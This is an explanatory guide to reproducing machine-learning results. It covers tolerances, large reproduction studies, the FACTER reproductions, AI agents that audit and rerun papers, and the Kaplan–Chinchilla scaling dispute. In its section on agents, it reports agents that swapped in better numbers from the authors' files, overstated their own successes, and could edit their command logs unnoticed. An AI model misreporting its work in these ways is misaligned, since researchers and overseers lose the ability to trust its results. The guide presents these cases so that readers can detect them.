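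Even a team that does all of this has trained only one full-sized model, and its claim should reflect that. The team can say that its model scored higher than the one it was compared with, give the uncertainty from the test set, and report the small runs as evidence that the method caused the difference.

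## Rerunning another team's experiment and judging the result

Suppose a second team reruns the classifier experiment and gets 93.2% instead of 94.0%. Whether this counts as agreement depends on what the team was testing and how much results normally vary. Agreement is easier to judge fairly if the team settled both questions before seeing the result.

### Planning the rerun

The team should first write down the claim it is testing. The claim should be specific enough that it could turn out to be false, such as "The new method's average score over several seeds is higher than the baseline's on these photographs" rather than "The new method works." Some published claims are too broad for any one study to test fully. For example, De Jong and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of FairAC*, could only partially test the claim that FairAC, a method for making predictions fairer, is a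 generic framework for many tasks.

The team then picks the experiment that needs the least computation to support the claim. To check that the published weights score 94.0%, the team only has to run them on the test photographs, but to check that the new method beats the baseline, it has to train both. When a paper uses several datasets, it makes sense to start with the smallest one that matters to the conclusion, though success there is weak evidence about the others.

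Next, the team fixes a tolerance, the largest difference it will accept as agreement. If training is deterministic and the setup is identical, the tolerance is zero. Otherwise it depends on the run-to-run variation. Suppose the original authors found a lead of 1.0 point with five seeds per method and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the second team can afford three seeds per method. The standard error of the difference between the two leads is:

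0.6 × √(2/5 + 2/3) = 0.62 points

By a t-test at the 5% level, the two leads differ significantly only if they are more than 1.35 points apart. The second team could therefore find the baseline 0.3 points ahead without contradicting the paper. With ten seeds per method, the margin falls to 0.96 points, so finding no lead would be just enough to count as a disagreement. It is better to calculate this margin before starting the runs.

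### Running it and writing to the authors

The team should first run the original code, unchanged, in its original software environment. If this reproduces the published score, the team can change one thing at a time, starting with the GPU, then the library versions, the data preparation and the training code. If the average score falls to 92.5% when the team substitutes its own data preparation, that change probably caused the drop. The team should run each step with several seeds, or it may mistake noise for the effect of a change. Changing one thing at a time can miss interactions, such as a learning rate that only suits the original batch size.

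A team that wants to test whether the paper alone is enough to reproduce the experiment should write its own version before opening the repository. Anyone who has read the code may fill gaps in the paper from memory without noticing.

If the results still differ, the team writes to the authors. A specific question, such as whether they removed duplicate photographs before or after dividing the data, is easier to answer than a general complaint. The team should publish what it learns, because later readers won't have the emails.

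The result can then be one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | What the second team might find | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 93.8% and 92.9%, both within the tolerance | the result holds on these data, although a mistake in shared code would still be there |
| Same ranking | 91.9% and 90.8%, both too low | the new method still seems better, but something in the setup differs |
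| Partial | a lead on one dataset but not on another | the claim is probably too broad |
| Contradicted | no lead, with enough seeds to have detected one | the claim is doubtful, unless the second team made a mistake |
| Could not be run | missing data, missing code or too little time | nothing either way |

In *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2024 Paper*, VanNostrand, Kanellis and colleagues (2025) rebuilt all of a database paper's figures almost identically from the scripts supplied with it. But VanNostrand also co-wrote the original paper, so this reproduction was less independent than one by strangers.

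### One person and 255 papers

Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes his attempts to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He didn't look at the authors' code, and he excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he managed to reproduce it. He reproduced 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5%.

Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper claimed that a method was 700 times faster, 300 times was close enough, because speedups depend heavily on how well each program is optimised. In comparisons between methods, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of those in the paper, or judged by eye when the output was something like a generated image. The 10% rule would be far too loose for the classifier,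 since a score of 84.6%, well below the baseline, would pass.

He also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. The table shows the share of papers he reproduced in some of the groups.

| Feature | Higher success | Lower success |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed to write the program | one: 45 of 45 | six or more: 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Authors' response to emails | replied: 22 of 26 (85%) | did not reply: 1 of 24 (4%) |
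| Hyperparameters | given: 138 of 192 (72%) | not given: 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Style of paper | mainly empirical: 66 of 80 (83%) | mainly theoretical: 31 of 84 (37%) |
| Length of the program | up to 500 lines: 82 of 103 (80%) | over 1,500 lines: 30 of 64 (47%) |
| Outline of the algorithm | resembles code: 14 of 17 (82%) | terse steps: 23 of 57 (40%) |
| Hardware needed | consumer GPU: 24 of 29 (83%) | cluster: 0 of 10 |
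| Authors' code | released: 92 of 136 (68%) | not released: 70 of 119 (59%) |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. Papers with more tables and fewer equations per page also did better. Papers with no outline of the algorithm did quite well (73%), perhaps because their authors explained the method properly in the text. The year and place of publication made no significant difference.

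The strongest predictor, the number of readings, is partly circular. A person struggling to reproduce a paper will reread it, so the count may reflect the difficulty as well as predict it.

The effect of authors' help is also uncertain. Raff contacted authors about only 50 papers, and those who answered may have been more careful to begin with. He suggests that a reply may also have motivated him to keep trying. His success rate was 63.5% for all 255 papers and 84% for the 26 whose authors replied. Gundersen and colleagues misread this as an increase from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted the authors. If all 22 successes with a reply had depended on it, his overall rate without replies would have been 55%. Still, an email takes little effort, and the association is strong enough to make it worth sending.

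Because Raff did all the work himself, a success shows that at least one capable person could rebuild the method from the paper. A failure is harder to interpret. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning but none of the six on Bayesian methods, and he says he isn't an expert in every topic he tried. He attempted many of the papers for a software library he was writing, and some described well-known methods that he could also look up in lecture notes. Someone else might have had a different success rate with the same papers.

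Whether a reproduction succeeds also depends on how long someone keeps trying. Raff reproduced one paper after 4.5 years of intermittent work, and it would have counted as a failure if he had stopped earlier. He suggests studying how long a reproduction takes instead of labelling papers as reproducible or not. He didn't record why his attempts failed, but he remembers unclear notation, missing steps, gradients that readers had to derive themselves, and small details that turned out to matter. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

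### Does released code help?

Gundersen and colleagues selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and set aside eight that needed new data or special hardware. They spent at most 40 hours on each of the remaining 22, using the authors' code whenever they could find it. They did not contact the authors, because they thought the published materials should be enough.

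| What was public | Studies | Every completed experiment agreed | Some agreed | None agreed | No experiment completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team counted a study as reproduced if at least one experiment agreed with the paper. By this standard, they reproduced 86% of the studies with code and data and 33% of those with data alone. This standard is generous. One of the five full successes with code had ten experiments, of which the team completed only one. One of the partial successes without code had 68 experiments, of which the team completed eight, and only one agreed with the paper. The sample is also small. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large between the groups would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

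Raff, by contrast, found no significant relationship between releasing code and reproducibility. The main reason is probably that he never used the code. Its release could help him only indirectly, for example if authors who share code also write clearer papers. The two findings can both be true, because Gundersen and colleagues ran the code, which could supply details that the papers left out.

The studies differ in other ways that might also explain the gap:

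- **The standard for success.** Counting partial successes doesn't explain Gundersen and colleagues' result. If only full successes count, the rates are 5 of 7 with code and 1 of 15 without, which is an even larger relative difference.
- **Time.** This could explain much more. Of the ten data-only studies in which nothing agreed, seven ended because the team ran out of time or computing power. If more of either had produced one matching experiment in each, the data-only rate would have been 12 of 15, or 80%. That is unlikely, but some of the benefit of code may simply be that it saves time, and Raff had years.
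- **Help from authors.** Only Raff asked for it, but it can account for at most nine points of his overall success rate.
- **Chance.** Raff's nine-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 21 points, so his data don't rule out a moderate benefit.

A better test would give several teams the same papers and the same time limit, but let only half of the teams see the code. Until somebody does this, it seems reasonable to conclude that code makes reproduction faster and more likely for those who use it, but that having code available doesn't show that the paper is complete.

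Gavornik (2025) argues that easy-to-use materials may discourage people from testing a method independently, because reusing code gives them false assurance that they are avoiding mistakes. Some teams therefore have good reason to write their own version, though the original code is still worth publishing.

### Why attempts fail

Gundersen and colleagues recorded 20 types of problem. The most common was an ambiguous description of the implementation, which affected 12 of the 22 studies. But problems with data were more closely associated with failure. The team couldn't reproduce any of the five studies whose named dataset differed from the version online, or any of the four that didn't explain how the data was split into training, validation and test sets.

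They also conclude that poor documentation of code hardly matters as long as the code is available, but their data are weak evidence for this. A team can usually discover that code is badly documented, or that its version is unclear, only when it has the code, and six of the seven studies with code succeeded. These problems would therefore appear mostly alongside successes even if they did some harm.

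A much larger project in psychology also suggests that the early stages of data work cause trouble. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams, organised by the Institute for Replication, that tried to reproduce 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025.

| Starting point | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Not reproduced |
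|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| The raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Missing files probably explain much of the difference. Authors had made the final dataset fully available in 74.6% of cases, but the raw data and the scripts for cleaning it were each fully available in only 46.3%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for machine learning, because rerunning a statistical analysis differs from training a model. But the classifier team could have the same problem if it published its cropped photographs without the originals or the cropping script. A second team could then reproduce the 94.0% without checking how the first team had prepared the data.

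Documentation seemed to matter more here than in Gundersen and colleagues' study. Starting from the final dataset, teams fully reproduced 14 of the 16 packages with a clear README, but only about half of the others. Packages with an unclear README did no better than those with none. Brodeur and colleagues caution that the groups are small and that authors who write clear instructions may also write better code.

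Some packages also seemed to have changed after publication, which made it hard to tell whether a discrepancy had been there from the start.

### Two teams on the same paper

When one team fails to reproduce a paper, a second attempt can help show whether the problem was the paper or the team. NeurIPS accepted two reports on each of two papers for its 2026 reproducibility track. One of those papers, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2025), concerns a network layer that multiplies two linear functions of its input and omits the usual further nonlinear step, so researchers can study what the layer does directly from its weights. The two teams share no members, and one of their reports won an Outstanding Paper Award, which recognizes the report and doesn't imply that the original claims held up.

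The other paper is *FACTER* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025), which presents a way to make a language model's film recommendations fairer without retraining it. The two reports on it share an author, Clara Rus, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between the two bilinear reports.

FACTER scores each recommendation. The score rises if the recommendation is far from what the user chose, or if similar users of a different gender, age or occupation get very different recommendations. A score above a threshold counts as a violation. After repeated violations of the same kind, the program adds an instruction to the prompt, for example to avoid recommending romances to women. The original paper reports up to 95.5% fewer violations with little loss of accuracy.

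For *Reproducing FACTER*, Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version of FACTER. Where the original paper was unclear, they consulted its authors and the released code. The table compares results on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with and without FACTER.

| Measure | Original paper | Reproduction, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, with FACTER's moving threshold | 112 → 5 (the paper doesn't make clear which threshold it used) | 42.7 → 9.0 |
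| Violations, with a fixed threshold | not given separately | 42.7 → 35.3 |
| Ranking accuracy (NDCG, higher is better) | 0.458 → 0.445 | 0.035 → 0.029 |
| Change in recommendations when the user's demographic details change (lower is better) | 0.742 → 0.591 | 0.667 → 0.702 |

The number of violations falls mostly because the threshold moves. In the released code, each violation moves the threshold 5% of the way towards the score that exceeded it. If the threshold is 1.40 and a recommendation scores 1.70, the new threshold is 1.415, so later recommendations have to be slightly worse to count as violations. The count drops from 42.7 to 9.0, but the first figure used the fixed threshold and the second used the moving one. With the fixed threshold for both, the count falls by only 7.4, slightly more than its standard deviation across seeds (about 6), and on the Amazon dataset it rises from 107.7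 to 110.7.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues also found that, among violations, the unfairness part of the score grew from 0.872 to 1.283 over three passes through the data. They take this as evidence that the added instructions don't work. The increase is weaker evidence than the fixed-threshold counts, because a rising threshold leaves only the worst cases in the average.

The accuracy scores differ by a factor of more than ten, and part of the reason may be how the original authors defined a correct recommendation. The reported NDCG (0.458) is higher than the reported recall (0.402), which is impossible if each user had only one correct film, as their paper and code both suggest. In that case, a user's recall is 1 if the film appears anywhere in the top ten, while NDCG is 1 only if it comes first and lower otherwise. The authors confirmed that using several correct films was consistent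 with their study, but the exact set remained unspecified. The second team counted the next ten films each user had reviewed as correct, and a more permissive definition would have given higher scores.

The team also tried an easier task, in which the model ranked 40 films that included the correct ones. FACTER's accuracy rose to 0.438, close to the original 0.445, but the team rightly didn't count this as a reproduction because the task was different. On this task, a fixed instruction to be fair did about as well as FACTER on most fairness measures.

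The verdict therefore depends on the claim. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues only partly reproduced the reduction in violations, because it largely disappears with a fixed threshold. They also found partial support for the claims that FACTER works on different datasets and with different language models. They did not reproduce the accuracy, but this doesn't contradict the original result, because they couldn't be sure they were scoring the same thing. They could not run UP5, the original paper's main fairness baseline, because its trained checkpoints were missing and its code was incompatible, so the claim that FACTER beats UP5 remains untested.

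## Using AI agents to check papers and rerun experiments

Few papers get as much scrutiny as FACTER did, because a careful reproduction takes a lot of skilled work. Researchers have started to give this work to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer, read the output and choose the next step.

An agent can check a paper by comparing its text with the code, or by running the experiment and comparing the results with the reported ones. The first method is inexpensive and needs no GPU. It can find places where the code does something the paper doesn't describe, but it can't determine what score the code would produce. Running the experiment can produce a score, but if the score is wrong or missing, somebody still has to find out why.

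### Comparing the code with the paper

AuditOwl is a program in which an agent looks for the code behind a paper's results and reports anything that doesn't match. A separate pass then tries to refute each finding to remove false alarms. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues ran it on 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers with experiments. They retrieved code for 87. AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in those papers and rated 388 as medium or high severity. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between the paper's description and the code.

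AuditOwl could trace every result it checked back to code in only 8% of the papers. The other 92% aren't necessarily wrong. If the classifier team released everything except the script for its baseline, AuditOwl couldn't trace the 93.0%, and the paper would fail this test even if all its numbers were right.

Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged two incorrect and ten trivial. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't show how many problems AuditOwl missed. *SciCoQA* (2026) measures how well language models detect discrepancies between papers and code. According to *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, the best model on this test found 46.7% of 92 real discrepancies. AuditOwl may do better, but a report with no findings is weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

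*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could predict the reproducibility problems that users report on GitHub. The researchers collected 7,553 of these reports, which GitHub calls "issues", covering 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. If an issue was closed, they restored the code to its state just before the report. They hid the issues and the version history, cut off internet access, and asked each agent to list likely problems without running anything. Another language model compared the first ten items on each list with the real issues.

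The best of the four agents they tested was OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.5. The table gives its results for ICLR 2026.

| Measure | Same or related problem | Same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one reported problem found | 89.7% | 59.7% |
| Papers with every reported problem found | 65.6% | 34.8% |
| Individual problems found | 58.1% | 25.4% |

A finding counts as related if, for example, the agent reports one missing checkpoint and the user had complained about another. Li and colleagues' headline figure of about 90% is based on this looser standard, which requires only one match per paper. The last row is a better guide to how much an agent would miss.

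To measure false alarms, the researchers gave the agents code in which the authors had already fixed a reported problem. The best agent still reported the fixed problem for 3.5% of papers. This test covers only that one false alarm, so the agent's other findings could still be wrong. The researchers' manual review is more reassuring. They checked the agent's top finding for 89 papers where it had missed the only reported problem, and found concrete evidence in the files for all 89 findings. The study included only papers with at least one reported problem, so it can't show whether agents can tell a good repository from a bad one.

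Agents were best at finding a wrong or incomplete setup, such as a script whose settings differ from the paper's. Such problems made up more than half of the issues. Agents did worse on crashes late in a run and on code that finishes but gives the wrong number, since these often show up only when somebody runs the code. The best agent cost an average of $1.26 per paper, so authors could easily afford this check before they submit.

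### Running the experiment

CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether agents can rerun the released code of papers already known to be reproducible. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have effectively saturated it, so it no longer distinguishes among good agents. CORE-Bench also leaves out papers with missing or broken code, which give a second team the most trouble.

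RECLAIM covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, some with full releases and some without code or weights. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the central claim. They set the target number, the tolerance and the GPU limit before any agent started. The agent gets the paper, the released materials and the target, but has to work out the right settings itself.

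One of the papers presents SharpZO, a method for adapting an image-text matching model without computing gradients. The agent's target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, using 16 labelled examples of each category. A result counts if it is within the tolerance the authors gave, or within 5% of the target (75.4% to 83.4%) if they gave none. The authors' training run took less than 13 minutes on one GPU, or about 0.07 hours on a faster H100. The agent gets 8 H100-hours for this experiment, and 32 or 96 for larger ones.

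Like Raff's 10% rule, the 5% tolerance is too loose for papers that claim small improvements. The classifier team's baseline, for example, would pass as a rerun of the team's new method. Salunkhe and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using other kinds of target for 37 of the papers, most often a baseline that the agent's result has to beat.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, grades each attempt from 0 to 10, and a grade of at least 8 counts as a success. It ignores the agent's own verdict, traces every reported number to the command that produced it, and recomputes scores from the saved outputs when the evidence is unclear. People who hadn't seen the model's grades also graded all 396 attempts that started. They agreed with the model fairly well about which had succeeded (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

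| What the authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 | Qwen3.6-27B | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% | 26% | 15% | 9% |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% | 27% | 18% | 15% |
| No code | 33 | 12% | 15% | 6% | 6% |

Every agent did worst on the papers without code. The effect of weights is much less clear. DeepSeek's drop from 41% to 27% could easily be due to chance, and the other three agents did no worse without weights. Authors also chose what to release, so the three groups of papers may differ in other ways.

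These rates are weak evidence of the best that AI could do in 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, and there were stronger models than the four they tested. In *ReproBridge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced at least 76.5% of 1,029 results from the authors' released code. The tasks were different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the ReproBridge result suggests that RECLAIM is better evidence about what makes reproduction hard than about what agents can do.

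The failures in RECLAIM had many causes. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. In 63, it wrote its own version of at least part of the method and never checked any of it against the paper's numbers. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 rebuilt a baseline that should have scored 61.4% and got 54.21%. It built on this version anyway and reached 40.82%, when the target was 65.9%. In another 46 attempts, the agent ran the wrong experiment.

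Agents rarely ran out of GPU time. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. For the largest experiments, the agents used only 6.2% of the hours available and succeeded once in 48 attempts. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per success.

Some agents also repaired faults in the released code. One paper presents LayerNorm Scaling, a change to a standard layer in language models. The released script converted the method's name to lower case, but the program checked for it in capitals, so the method was never switched on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the mismatch by comparing the repository with an older copy in the supplementary files. After the repair, it got a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 24.93, close enough to the target of 25.76.

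The grader counted this as a successful reproduction. But the agent's baseline had also improved, from the published 26.73 to 25.07, so the new method's lead shrank from 0.97 to 0.14. The grader noted the smaller lead but still gave the attempt 8 out of 10. One seed per method is too few to tell whether the lead is really smaller, but a reader who saw only the verdict wouldn't know that its size was in question.

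Developers can also train an agent for this work. Faraday's developers built 310 tasks, each to reproduce a figure from one of 100 papers, and trained the agent with reinforcement learning, using an automated judge to score its attempts. They say that Faraday, released in August 2026, implements the mechanism behind a claim instead of writing the expected output into the program, and that it scales experiments down more faithfully than general-purpose agents. Human experts preferred its work to that of Claude and Codex, but they compared only attempts where the automated judge already favoured Faraday. Their preference supports the judge's assessments in those cases, but doesn't show how often Faraday is better overall.

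### Two mass reproductions of ICML 2026

In the summer of 2026, two projects used agents to check papers from a whole conference. Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, ran the larger one, an open challenge from 15 July to 2 August. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), participants picked a paper, set their own coding agent to work on it, and published a logbook of its experiments, simplifications and failures. An automated judge then decided which of the paper's claims the logbook had verified.

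Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested in the logbooks. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Many other attempts were inconclusive because materials were missing or the tests were too small.

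The small tests are unsurprising given the budget. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, which buys ten hours on an H100 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume. In their guide for agents, also called *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers told agents to record the scale of each experiment relative to the paper's and to label a much-reduced version "toy". However, agents could replace a closed model with a similar open one without using that label, as long as the model was not the paper's contribution and they documented the change. Allowing substitutes makes more papers testable, but a claim that fails on a substitute model may still be true of the original.

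The challenge uncovered real mistakes, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between a paper's theory and its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. Authors confirmed several findings and began to correct their papers. But reviewers also found that some claimed falsifications were wrong. The organisers offered a prize for the best falsification or negative result, which gave participants a reason to look for errors and perhaps to announce them too soon. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, which seems essential in such a contest.

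SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, examined all 168 papers that ICML chose for oral presentation, about 0.7% of submissions. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, reports that SAI finished rerunning 105 of them. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

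The article describes those eight as the only papers that passed, which is misleading because SAI's score counts a claim as unreproduced even if nobody managed to test it. The median score was 28% to 30%, but it rose to between 42% and 50% after SAI left out experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had. Even the higher figures include failures caused by broken dependencies and missing files. Four papers relied on models that their owners had since withdrawn.

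SAI also estimated the cost of rerunning each paper in full at Google Cloud's public prices. The median was about $8,900, but seventeen papers would cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. The attempts in RECLAIM cost so much less mainly because each one targets a single result from the cheapest experiment that supports the paper's main claim. Anyone checking many papers on a limited budget should probably do the same, though a success leaves the larger experiments untested.

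### Finding out why an attempt failed

An agent's failure counts against a paper only after somebody has ruled out the other explanations.

| Possible source of the failure | What to check |
|---|---|
| Released materials | whether the files are complete, and whether the code and checkpoint match the settings in the paper |
| Agent | whether it ran the right experiment and could reproduce the baseline |
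| Budget | how large the experiment was compared with the original, and why it stopped |
| Automated judge | whether a second judge and a human reader reach the same verdict |
| Paper | whether the result still fails with several seeds and after the authors have replied |

Failures caused by faulty materials are easy to blame on the agent. *ReproBridge* gave the same agents either the original release or an improved version of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 72.1% of the tasks with the original and 91.8% with the improved version. Poor packaging therefore caused many of the failures, though a better agent might have coped with it.

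The baseline is the most useful check on the agent. When MiniMax-M2.7 got 54.21% for a baseline that should have scored 61.4%, its setup was wrong, so its low score for the new method was almost no evidence about the paper. If the baseline matches and only the new method falls short, the problem is more likely to be in the new method or in the agent's version of it. A second attempt by a different agent helps to tell which. If one attempt succeeds and another fails, the success is usually more informative, because there are many more ways to fail than to get the right number honestly.

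An agent can also get the right number dishonestly. It might copy the number from the paper, hard-code it, or report a result file that came with the repository. In nine of the RECLAIM attempts, the main problem was that the agent got a result outside the tolerance and then reported a better one from the authors' files. Agents' own verdicts are also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the grader confirmed 10. Chen and Hooi examined five collections of AI-written papers and found fabrication in between 10% and 81.5% of the papers in each.

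Tracing each number to the command that computed it, and recomputing it from the saved predictions, can expose fabricated results. Tracing requires a trustworthy log of the commands. In RECLAIM, the agents could edit the folder that held their command log, and nothing would have detected a change. Keeping a copy where the agent can't write would be safer. These checks matter just as much when an agent reports that a paper is wrong, because the agent may have fabricated the low score.

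Scaled-down tests also need care because they can mislead in either direction. Suppose an agent trains the classifier for 5 passes instead of 50 and finds that the baseline beats the new method. The new method may learn more slowly at first, so this result doesn't contradict a claim about 50 passes. The agent should report "inconclusive" unless the authors claimed that their method also wins in short runs. In the Hugging Face challenge, some counterexamples appeared only late in an experiment, so short runs missed them and wrongly seemed to support the paper.

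A failure blamed on the GPU budget also needs checking against how much of the budget the agent used. If the agent used all of it and was still making progress, the experiment may need more time. If it stopped with most of the budget left, as agents in RECLAIM usually did, more GPU hours probably wouldn't have helped.

Automated judges can disagree about whether an agent obtained a result properly, even when its number matches the published one. In *ReproBridge*, Codex and Claude judged the same 838 results in which Claude Sonnet 5 had matched the published number. Codex rejected 51 and Claude rejected four. Claude may have been too lenient or Codex too strict, and only a person who reads the disputed cases can tell. That person should also read some cases on which the judges agree, since both could make the same mistake.

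The most convincing evidence against a paper often doesn't depend on a failed run. SAI found a paper whose main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's weights, but 6.31% of the weights in the released checkpoint had been trained. Anyone can confirm this by inspecting the file. The authors might have uploaded the wrong checkpoint, though, so it is fair to ask them before concluding that the claim is false.

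*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes how the STAI-X 2026 conference used agents to check 133 figures and tables in 36 papers. One agent checked each result, another verified the check, and people compared every regenerated figure with the original. Human reviewers confirmed 20 problems in ten papers and raised them with the authors on GitHub. The agents then reassessed those papers, and the authors settled the remaining concerns by clarifying or revising their work. The agents' commands took only 6.34 hours to run in the first round, so a small conference could do this every year.

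## Using released code and data to settle a disagreement

Sometimes two careful teams publish conflicting results, and rerunning both experiments exactly would only reproduce the conflict. Settling the disagreement requires finding which difference between the experiments caused it. In one well-known case, two leading laboratories disagreed about how large a language model should be.

### Two rules for dividing compute

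Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text:

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best number of weights grows as compute raised to the power 0.88. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the exponent at about 0.5. Given 100 times as much compute, a developer using Kaplan's exponent would train a model 58 times as large on 1.7 times as much text, while one using Hoffmann's would increase both tenfold.

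Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3. Hoffmann's team followed its own rule to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. This was good evidence for the new rule but didn't explain what was wrong with the old one. Hoffmann's team suspected learning-rate decay, the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during training. Kaplan's team had planned the decay for very long runs, so in shorter runs the rate hardly fell.

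*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing the setup one step at a time. It used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million weights and two collections of web text. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above, except that the last row removes the decay.

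| Setup | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Best number of tokens per weight (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's main settings | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Fit the decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

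Kaplan's team had left the network's last layer out of its calculation of model size and compute. This makes little difference for large models, but it left out roughly 90% of the compute for the smallest ones. The best models for small compute budgets therefore looked much smaller than they were, and the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does.

The warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the entire best run for some small models, so small models had to train on more text than they should have needed just to finish it. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of weights in the model.

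Fitting the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, though Hoffmann's team had thought this change essential. Kaplan's batches held 524,288 tokens, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. In the last step, Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimizer's averaging settings separately for each model size. This had a larger effect, bringing the exponent to about 0.5 even with a constant learning rate. Decay still improved the models, but it wasn't the reason the two rules differed.

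The size of each step might depend on the order in which the changes are made. But the first and last rows are close to the two published results, which is strong evidence that the changes together explain the disagreement.

Porian and colleagues worked in their own software, with a more modern network design. They needed the batch size, warmup and decay that Kaplan's team had used, and the team's paper gave all three. One of its figures also showed the problem, since the best number of training steps for many budgets was close to or below the length of the warmup. Porian and colleagues released their code, data and checkpoints, so a sceptic can reanalyse the runs without paying to repeat them.

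Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also attribute the disagreement to how weights were counted. When they simulated Hoffmann's study with small models and left out the embedding weights (which turn tokens into numbers), as Kaplan's team had, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's. They call this omission the primary cause, whereas counting the last layer closed only 0.13 of the 0.34 gap in the RefinedWeb runs. The two accounts conflict less than this suggests, because Pearce and Song were explaining an exponent of 0.73, which Kaplan's team had obtained after trying to correct for the batch size, and so had a smaller gap to explain.

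### A fault in the winning result

Hoffmann's team had estimated its rule in three ways, and the third didn't quite agree with the others. It fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The exponent for the best model size is β / (α + β). Hoffmann's team estimated it at 0.454, with a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Their formula implied about 70 tokens per weight for a model like Chinchilla, but they had trained Chinchilla on about 20 per weight.

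Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to repeat the fit, but the results of the individual runs were public only as coloured dots in a figure. The figure was a vector graphic, a file that stores the position and colour of every dot. They read off each run's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the colour, to within about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs. They set aside five extreme ones and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240:

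0.3658 / (0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.513

The new fit implies about 20 tokens per weight, which agrees with Chinchilla and the other two methods. It is also much less certain than the published fit. Its 80% interval for the exponent is about 0.05 wide, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Rounding caused part of the discrepancy. The paper gave β as 0.28, but a comment in its source files gave 0.2849. For a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens, this difference changes the last term of the formula by about 13%. Even with the unrounded values, the original formula fitted the recovered data significantly worse than the new one.

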